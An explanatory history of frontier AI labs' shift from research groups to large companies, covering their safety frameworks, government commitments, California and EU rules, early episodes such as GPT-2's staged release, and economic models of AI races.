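# How frontier AI labs grew from research organisations into large technology companies, and what happened to their safety commitments

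## Background: the companies, their safety promises and the ways a promise can weaken

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability currently available. This history centres on three of them: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, which makes Gemini. Meta and xAI, the company Elon Musk started in 2023, also train large models and have published their own safety promises. As these companies grew, they promised in writing to test their models for dangerous abilities and, in some circumstances, to hold them back. Several later rewrote these promises. Critics blame commercial growth, while the companies give other reasons.

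Google bought DeepMind, a London research company, in 2014. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research group with nothing to sell. It added a profit-making arm in 2019 and released ChatGPT in November 2022, but for a while it treated products almost as an afterthought. In a July 2024 passage that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out that OpenAI took six months to release a ChatGPT app for iPhones and eight for Android. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic were by then both turning into something like regular product companies. In November 2026 Anthropic became the first major AI lab to list its shares on a stock market, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

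### How a safety promise works

A safety commitment is a company's public promise about how it will test, secure, release or withhold its models. Many important commitments are conditional. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) sets out the pattern: if a model has a certain capability, the company must have certain protections in place or delay the model.

The Carnegie primer gives a sample rule for a model that could talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The company may release the model only if even determined users reliably fail to get that advice from the released version. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with a copy could remove the model's refusals. Until the company can do both, it should neither release the model nor even store it. In practice, that probably means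 pausing development when the warning signs appear.

Companies collect rules like this in a frontier safety framework, a published policy listing the dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the non-profit evaluator that introduced the idea. Nine of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development. xAI's included conditions for halting a release but not for halting development.

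The "if" half of the rule is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. In the versions that METR compared, a model reached OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gave novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. A model reached Anthropic's equivalent threshold if it significantly helped people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI required safeguards before it released a model at the High level. At the higher "Critical" level, it also required them during development, even if it didn't plan to release the model.

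A company runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do serious harm, to find out whether it has reached a threshold. The ideal test for the weapons case would give people with no expertise the model and some basic equipment, tell them to build the weapon, and compare their success with a control group's. Nobody can responsibly run that test. Testers can have volunteers attempt the hardest steps with a harmless substitute, but such trials are expensive and take months. When the Carnegie Endowment described the field in 2024, the most common tests were far simpler, such as sets of questions about biology or chemistry. These are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them probably could not stand in for an expert adviser, but one that does well might still be harmless.

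Test scores can mislead. A model that scores badly might do better with different prompts, further training or more tools, and one that scores well might have memorised answers from its training data. Some companies therefore leave a buffer and act when a model seems to be getting close to the threshold. Whether a promise's condition has been met is often a matter of opinion, and the company itself usually decides.

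A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. Early versions varied in firmness. In the 2024 texts that the Carnegie Endowment compared, OpenAI would release only models that scored "medium" or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing only those that scored "high" or lower. Anthropic committed to pausing both deployment and development as needed. Google DeepMind wrote that it would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols", which let it choose an alternative to stopping. A framework may also contain a competitor clause, which lets the company relax its promises or make them conditional based on what rivals do.

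Outsiders learn about the tests mainly from the system card, the report on testing and risks that a company publishes with a model. Google calls its version a model card. A company can test a model thoroughly but publish the card weeks late, or rush the tests and publish the card on release day, so promises about testing and publication need separate checks.

### Promises to governments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made the first big set of shared promises, eight commitments to the Biden White House. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to have staff and outsiders test models for dangerous behaviour (known as red-teaming), protect unreleased weights from theft, and publish a report on safety testing with each significant new model. The other commitments included sharing information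 about risks, watermarking AI-generated images, and using AI on problems such as climate change.

The terms of the commitments were lenient. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, this meant a company could release a model slightly weaker than a rival's best without red-teaming it or reporting on it. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the signer's own best (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The companies intended the commitments to last only until regulation covered substantially the same issues. No one set up a way to monitor compliance. Wang and colleagues found much of the wording vague and, for the average signer, could find public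 evidence of only 53% of the promised conduct.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, went further. Sixteen companies agreed to them, including all five of the labs named above. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each would set thresholds at which it would judge a severe risk intolerable unless it had adequate protections. In extreme cases, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

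That amounts to a pause commitment. But the companies choose the thresholds, with "input from trusted actors" such as their home governments, and assess whether a model has crossed them. Signers may also let their approach "evolve", given the state of the science, if they say so publicly and explain why. A company can therefore loosen its framework and arguably still be within the Seoul commitments.

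### What became law

California turned part of this into a legal duty. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, having vetoed a stricter bill the year before, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law's main duties fall on developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations of compute (the computing power used to train and run models) and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to the bill's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

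Such a company has to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets thresholds, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors. If the company fails to follow its own framework, the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The company also has to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments before or when it releases a new frontier model. It can do this in a system card, so publishing the card late can now be illegal, where previously it was only embarrassing.

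California's legislature did not set a threshold or require any company to pause. A company that breaks its promises can face a financial penalty, but it may change its framework if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The $1 million fine is also small, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that the main duties cover. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi and twelve co-authors defend the design as a first step. They argue that the companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the state lets them devise their own practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and learns enough to write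 better rules later. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The European Union set legal duties first and added promises afterwards. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" (roughly, large-scale) risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. Signatories to its safety chapter adopt and maintain a framework, according to *AI Act Documents*. They also base decisions to develop or release a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable, according to a measure quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). They still define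 their own risk tiers, but the tiers must be measurable.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code and xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that Meta has not signed. Companies that don't sign the code must still comply with the Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, far more than in California.

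### Four outcomes, and the trouble with "erosion"

When a promise comes due, or is about to, one of four things can happen:

- The company keeps it, in full and on time.
- The company meets it late or only in part.
- The company rewrites it, weakening or withdrawing it before the situation it covered arises.
- The company breaks it while it is still in force.

Suppose a company has promised to hold back any model that can guide a novice in making a biological weapon until its safeguards block such use, and to publish its test results on release. If the company develops such a model, waits until the safeguards work, and publishes the results on release, it has kept the promise. If the safeguards are ready but the results come out a month after the model, it has met the promise late. If it deletes the rule while its best model is still well short of that capability, it has rewritten the promise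 before it applied. If it releases the model without the safeguards while the rule is still in force, it has broken the promise. Until a model reaches that capability or the company changes the text, the promise is untested.

It can be hard to tell whether a company has broken a promise or is only late in keeping it. At the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023, four developers agreed to let the government test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Whether they were late or in breach depends on the exact terms of the agreement and on whether they had released a covered model in the meantime. The Seoul deadline is easier to check. METR's December 2025 list of companies with frameworks, dated ten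 months after the frameworks were due, includes ten of the sixteen original signers. The missing six are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. All five labs covered here are on the list, though that alone does not show that each met the deadline.

People who complain that safety promises have "eroded" may mean any of the last three outcomes, and each requires different evidence. Dates show whether a company acted late, and comparing successive versions of a policy shows whether it was rewritten. A breach is usually the hardest to prove, because it can depend on what a company's tests had found by the day of release, which outsiders seldom know. A breach can also be less serious than a rewrite. A company that misses a publication deadline by a week has broken its word in a small way, while one that openly removes a pause commitment and explains why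 may have broken nothing but left the public with much less protection. Some rewrites strengthen a promise or replace a vague one with a precise one, and it would be odd to call those erosion.

Even when a promise has clearly weakened, the cause is still an open question. The leading labs all grew over the same few years, so there are few labs that stayed small to compare them with. During those years, rivals also caught up, governments changed their policies, and evaluators learned which tests worked. A company might drop a threshold because it blocked a profitable product or because its researchers had concluded that nobody could measure it, and the new policy could read much the same in either case.

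Timing also makes it hard to tell whether growth weakened the companies' promises. The White House commitments and the first framework date from the middle of 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a mass-market business. The companies had not made such detailed promises before the commercial turn, so it is hard to know how they would have treated them then. A lab that has signed several sets of commitments also has more chances to fall short than it did when it had signed none. Stronger evidence that growth was responsible would be a rewrite made just as a threshold was about to delay a product, internal records showing that revenue drove the decision, or a consistent difference between labs under more and less commercial pressure.

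## Historical records: how the labs worked before ChatGPT

The labs made few detailed safety promises before 2023, so the evidence about their early years consists mostly of founding documents, release decisions and later accounts by people who were there. The labs usually put research ahead of products, if they had products at all. But the need for money, disputes about safety and complaints of secrecy all appeared well before ChatGPT.

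### DeepMind's attempts to limit Google's control

DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in January 2014, reportedly for about £400 million, and asked for an ethics board as part of the deal. In *DeepMind and Google* (2019), published in The Economist's magazine 1843, Hal Hodson reported that a signed agreement gave this board control over any artificial general intelligence DeepMind created (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work). Google never published a list of the board's members. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes a single meeting, held in 2015 at Musk's rocket company SpaceX, that convinced Musk the board was worthless.

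DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for more independence, Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021. Among other ideas, they proposed a legal structure used by non-profits, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks in April 2021 and left oversight to a review council made up mostly of its senior executives.

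Meanwhile DeepMind worked much like a research institute. It published papers, earned its income from other parts of Google's parent company, and had no consumer product. It described a large language model, Gopher, in December 2021 and a chatbot, Sparrow, in September 2022, but released neither to the public. DeepMind could work this way only as long as Google was willing to fund it. After ChatGPT came out, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, and gave the new unit the job of building Gemini. DeepMind's founders had earlier sought a structure that might have let them refuse, but they failed to get it.

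### OpenAI's founding, its Charter and its first investors

Musk and Sam Altman became co-chairs of OpenAI in December 2015. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described a non-profit whose research would be "free from financial obligations". OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and share any patents with the world. Donors committed $1 billion, although OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. On an early mission page, from when it had 60 full-time staff, OpenAI said it aimed to build "safe AGI" and spread the benefits as widely as possible.

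In private, the founders were less attached to openness. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote to Musk in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He added that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed. OpenAI published the exchange in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024) while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, so it had a reason to pick messages that suited its case. Still, Sutskever sent the email three weeks after the launch, long before OpenAI had customers or investors.

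In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of the principles it would follow. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI could become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI also warned that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published.

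The promise was bold but vague. OpenAI didn't say who would decide whether a rival shared its values, or how anyone would estimate the odds of success. The promise also didn't cover a race with a careless rival, which is arguably the most dangerous kind.

By this time OpenAI needed far more money than its donors were giving. It was competing with corporate labs that often didn't have to pay market rates for computing, and Musk, the biggest early donor, had cut back and left the board in early 2018, according to Fortune (2019). In March 2019 OpenAI therefore set up a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, under the non-profit's control. Early investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment (TechCrunch), and anything above that would go to the non-profit. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (2020), the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan recalled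 holding back a post about the change because "lots of people were yelling".

On paper, the new company had strong protections for its mission. OpenAI (2019) announced that every investor and employee signed an agreement putting the company's duty to the Charter first, even if it cost them their whole stake. Board members with a financial stake had to stay in the minority and could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI repeated that it would merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race, even if investors got nothing. At the time, it had about 100 employees and no commercial products, and it hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe AGI.

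Four months later, in July 2019, OpenAI announced that Microsoft was investing $1 billion and would become its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI said that building a product would have changed its focus, so it planned to license some of its technology instead. In June 2020 it began selling access to its language model GPT-3, ending the plan it had made about fifteen months earlier to leave commercial products until after AGI.

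### Whether the Charter promise still stands

OpenAI's promise to stop and assist still seems to hold on paper. The Charter was on the company's website in June 2026 with the promise intact. In early 2023, after ChatGPT's success, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause among the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

The Charter's legal backing is weaker than it was. In 2019 OpenAI described the Charter's aims as OpenAI LP's primary fiduciary obligation, meaning the duty its managers had to put first. When OpenAI later turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a public purpose against shareholders' interests, it agreed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that the new company would publish the Charter as a description of the principles it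 "will use to execute the Mission". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) reads this as a renewal of the promise, and quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter a key concession. It also points out that the promise is not legally binding, because OpenAI left it out of the company's certificate of incorporation.

Six months after signing, OpenAI published a different set of principles. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) listed five, from "democratization" to "adaptability", and left out any promise to stop competing. Desmarais (2026) pointed out the omission in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. Altman came closest to the old clause when he wrote that he expected OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. He did not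 specify what would trigger this or say that OpenAI would give up its own project. That June, OpenAI (2026) said in its policy agenda that the five new principles guide its work.

OpenAI also writes about competition more warmly than it did in 2018. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Altman and fellow co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that from a commercial perspective competition "drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power. They also took a safety position by backing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but this is different from helping a rival finish first.

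OpenAI has neither carried out its Charter promise nor openly withdrawn it. An outsider would find it very hard to show a breach, since OpenAI can always conclude that no rival is close enough to AGI or careful enough. That was equally true in 2018, when the promise required nothing of OpenAI because nobody was close to AGI. But investors then had to accept that the Charter took priority over their financial interests. The company's main obligation to the Charter now is to keep it publicly posted as a guide.

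### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's best-known early decision to withhold a model came on 14 February 2019, when it introduced GPT-2 in *Better Language Models and Their Implications*. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from about eight million web pages. It could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly convincing prose, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others online or automate spam and abuse.

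OpenAI published a research paper and the smallest version of the model. It held back the larger versions, the training data and the training code, and said it would discuss the strategy again in six months. It then released the model in stages over the rest of the year:

| Date in 2019 | Largest version released | Share of full size |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
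| 20 August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

Between releases, OpenAI gave the larger versions to a few outside research groups and watched for misuse. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing. The average score was 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the full model. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute found that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for several extremist ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but thought this too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse when it released the full model in November, just under nine months after the announcement.

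In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent master's students at Brown University, released their own copy of the full GPT-2 model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI's decision to withhold the weights had therefore delayed others by a few months at most.

Many researchers thought at the time that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention. Altman wrote in 2026 that the worry was "obviously" misplaced in retrospect, but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, its strategy of releasing systems step by step and learning from how people use them. Both judgments can be right, because OpenAI could not have known in February that misuse would be rare, and the staged release was a reasonable way to find out. But no written rule required the delay and no test result would have ended it, so OpenAI decided when to end it at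 its own discretion.

The delay also cost OpenAI little, since it had no product waiting on the release. OpenAI did sell access to GPT-3, through its own servers, and kept the weights private. In its June 2020 announcement, it gave several reasons: the income would pay for research, few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and OpenAI could cut off people who misused it. This approach was both cautious and profitable, so it is weak evidence of either motive.

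OpenAI was much less cautious about building models than about releasing them. According to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), Dario Amodei, who co-led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, argued that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible but delay releasing them, and use the lead to make them safe. He wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when most researchers considered a few dozen a lot. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. GPT-3 then encouraged DeepMind and others to put more into large language models, which helped start the race between labs.

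### Anthropic's founding and the Claude it held back

Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020. The company announced that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus "less on product development and more on research". Seven former OpenAI employees, led by Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), several former employees say the founders left mainly because they felt that OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with a technology as powerful as AI. Some add that personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei played a part.

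Amodei said on Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2024 that the group left because it had its own vision of how to build AI carefully and found it unproductive to argue with someone else's. He denied the common claim that the split was a protest against the Microsoft deal. In either case, experienced staff had lost confidence in OpenAI's handling of safety two years before ChatGPT, when the company was still small and earned very little.

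Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided "to prioritize using it for safety research rather than public deployments" because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities (*Core Views on AI Safety*, 2023). OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023, once a public release no longer advanced the frontier much.

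Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot before ChatGPT is the strongest example of restraint from the period, because it probably gave up a commercial advantage and no written policy required it to. The explanation comes from Anthropic itself, and it appeared after ChatGPT had made the decision look either noble or unlucky. But earlier evidence partly supports it. In April 2022, Anthropic researchers published a paper on a helpful and harmless assistant they had trained, so the company had a working chatbot that it wasn't selling.

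Holding Claude back did not prevent a race. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard rumours that Anthropic was developing a chatbot and hurried to release their own. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) also suggests that the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies. A lab that holds back a model its rivals know about takes on the disadvantages of waiting and may get little of the benefit. Anthropic's leaders had already been through this when they wrote their first formal safety policy in 2023.

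### What the mission statements show

American non-profits describe their mission in a tax return every year, so there is a yearly record of how OpenAI has presented itself. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compiles the wording from 2016 to 2024. In 2016 OpenAI wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" and openly share its plans, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It dropped the sentence about sharing in 2018, the year of the Charter. In 2021 the stated mission changed from helping the world build safe AI to OpenAI developing and responsibly deploying it itself. In 2022 OpenAI added "safely", making its goal AI "that safely benefits humanity".

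In its filing for 2024, OpenAI cut its mission statement to one sentence: to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The statement no longer mentions safety or freedom from financial pressure. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) connects the loss of "safely" to OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company. The timing fits, since OpenAI set out its first restructuring plan in December 2024. But the new sentence is nearly word for word the mission in the 2018 Charter, so OpenAI did not invent it for investors. The word "safely" had also been there for only two years, although "safe AI technology" had appeared in some form since the start. The removal of the line about financial return is more telling. OpenAI kept that line in its filings for years after it took Microsoft's money, when it was already hard to believe, and removed it only when it was preparing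 to loosen the non-profit's control of the business.

OpenAI's founding announcement shows a smaller change. In the copy that Ariel Conn republished the same day in *OpenAI Announced* (2015), OpenAI hopes to see AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. The version on OpenAI's website now reads only "as possible". The edit could date from that same week, so we can conclude little from it about the company's later growth.

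Anthropic's equivalent statement of purpose has hardly changed. Anthropic has always been a public benefit corporation rather than a non-profit, so the statement is in its incorporation papers. In 2021 its purpose was to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's cultural, social and technological improvement. Willison found that every later version up to 2024 replaced the part about improvement with "for the long term benefit of humanity". This stability is poor evidence that Anthropic's conduct stayed the same, because the purpose is broad enough to fit almost any business plan and never included a clause renouncing financial return that Anthropic could later remove.

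### Problems that came before ChatGPT

Despite the withheld models, people who looked closely at OpenAI in those years often disagreed that the early labs were careful and the later ones were not. For *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world* (MIT Technology Review, 2020), Karen Hao spent time at OpenAI and interviewed dozens of people. Hao found a company that guarded its secrets and its image, and argued that competition and the need for money had eroded its founding ideals before it had sold anything to the public.

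Few of OpenAI's rules from this time are specific enough to check. In June 2022 OpenAI and two other developers, Cohere and AI21 Labs, published joint best practices for releasing language models. They recommended prohibiting misuse, evaluating models and working with outsiders, but set no danger level at which a company would have to delay a release. OpenAI had one firmer arrangement, a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft that was supposed to approve the two companies' most powerful models before release.

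In late 2022, at about the time of ChatGPT's launch, Microsoft reportedly tested a version of its Bing search engine in India with an early, unreleased GPT-4, without that board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to Kevin Roose of The New York Times in June 2024 and said that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the test. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4. After Roose's article appeared, it confirmed that some tests had used an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

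According to Keach Hagey's March 2025 account in The Wall Street Journal, Altman told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Another director learned of the India test from an employee in passing, although Altman had just spent hours briefing the directors. These accounts come from people in conflict with Altman, whom the directors briefly removed in 2023, but Microsoft's confirmation supports the central fact that it skipped a safety check.

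That is as close to a clear breach as anything on record from the period, and it happened too early for ChatGPT's success to have caused it. Commercial pressure may still have played a part, because the partner that skipped the check was OpenAI's main investor and was testing a product.

### What the early years can serve as a baseline for

Researchers can use the early period as a baseline for practices that left dated records, such as how long the labs held back finished models, how much of their research they published, and how their legal documents ranked the mission against investors' returns. OpenAI published far more in 2016 than it does now, and its 2019 investors accepted terms that put the Charter above their returns. Some practices outlasted the research-led period. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it publicly in March 2023.

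Commercial pressure began at different times at different labs. OpenAI had investors from 2019 and a product from 2020, so only its first three years or so were free of it. Anthropic sold nothing until 2023 but raised money from investors from the beginning. DeepMind belonged to Google throughout, and was protected because Google was willing to wait for returns. None of the three did frontier research for long without a company or an investor to satisfy.

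The period also can't serve as a baseline for how well labs keep promises about dangerous models, because they had made hardly any such promises and had no such models. GPT-2's text often became incoherent within a page. Releasing the full model on the first day would probably have done little harm, and OpenAI gave up little by waiting. Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude in 2022 was a better test of what a lab would give up, but it was one decision by a company with no customers. It doesn't show whether the same people would have held back a more dangerous model once thousands of businesses depended on them.

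## Theory: why growth might weaken safety promises, and why it might not

A lab with thousands of business customers has more to lose by holding back a model than Anthropic had in 2022. It also has more money to spend on testing and a bigger reputation to protect. Economists, philosophers and researchers who study industrial accidents have suggested several ways growth might weaken a safety promise, while the companies and some of their defenders have suggested ways it might help.

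### Competition between labs

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

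A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. If it chooses safety *s*, the follower has two options:

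- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, so the follower can expect *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can overtake, by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It then wins and can expect almost *s* − Δ.

The follower has no reason to overtake as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore stay ahead with a safety level of up to its lead divided by enmity, or with complete safety if that ratio is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

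With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.25 without losing the race, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader can raise safety to 0.5, and the chance of disaster drops to 50%. A leader that chose 0.5 while enmity was still 0.8 would lose the race, because the follower's expected payoff would be 0.1 from letting it win and nearly 0.3 from overtaking it.

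Extra teams raise the risk of disaster because they tend to narrow the lead. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.6, and enmity is 0.8, the formula in the paper gives a 75% chance of disaster with two teams and 87.5% with five.

The model doesn't include a company's size or revenue. Growth could raise enmity if a company with investors and customers minds losing more than a research group did. It could also shrink the lead if a booming market attracts strong rivals. Either change would reduce safety even if the people in charge cared about it as much as ever. But a company that used its revenue to pull further ahead could take more care and still stay in front.

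The teams in this model choose once and never react to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that the model therefore leaves out what rivals can observe and how they might coordinate over time. This omission makes a big difference to Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 finding that a race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about one another's capabilities. If neither of the two teams in the last example knew its own capability or the other's, the chance of disaster would be 62.5% instead of 75%.

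Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, conclude nearly the opposite, that secrecy makes restraint harder. In their model, two profit-seeking firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses to let safety research or its rival catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can last. When progress is hidden, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A promise to publish test results could therefore help labs restrain one another, if they can respond to what they learn.

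Gan (2026) tries to quantify these pressures in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three labs divide their compute among serving customers, improving capabilities and researching safety. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared limit on capability research would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's worked example, and assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research.

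Gan also finds that one lab achieves much less by slowing down alone, since its rivals slow only part of the way. A lab that keeps a pause commitment therefore risks losing its commercial lead, while the public gets only part of the protection that a rule for all labs would bring. In September 2026 all five labs covered here, along with the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan points out that the accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model each lab gains as much as before from going faster.

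There is a little experimental evidence on whether people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately, but they raised a player's risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

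The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People chose the unsafe move about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In a further exploratory analysis of data from 338 participants, people were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so. People who were behind also seemed to take more risks, but this was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the fullest analysis. The players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment gives only modest support to the idea that labs copy each other's shortcuts.

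### Dependence on investors

In the race models, a lab can always choose caution if it accepts the consequences. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that a frontier lab can't do this for long. They reasoned, as Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, that only large investors and compute suppliers can pay for training runs costing billions of dollars, and that these funders won't tolerate safety commitments that reduce returns. A lab that put safety first would lose its funding and fall behind, so the labs still at the frontier would be the ones that maximise profit, whatever their founders wanted.

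Hermle and Leicht concluded that companies would discard voluntary safety policies "once they become inconvenient". They also expected companies to oppose outside regulation or shape it to suit themselves. They accepted that a safe product is often the most profitable one, so they didn't expect companies to neglect safety in general, but they did expect trouble where a rule would stop a company from doing something profitable.

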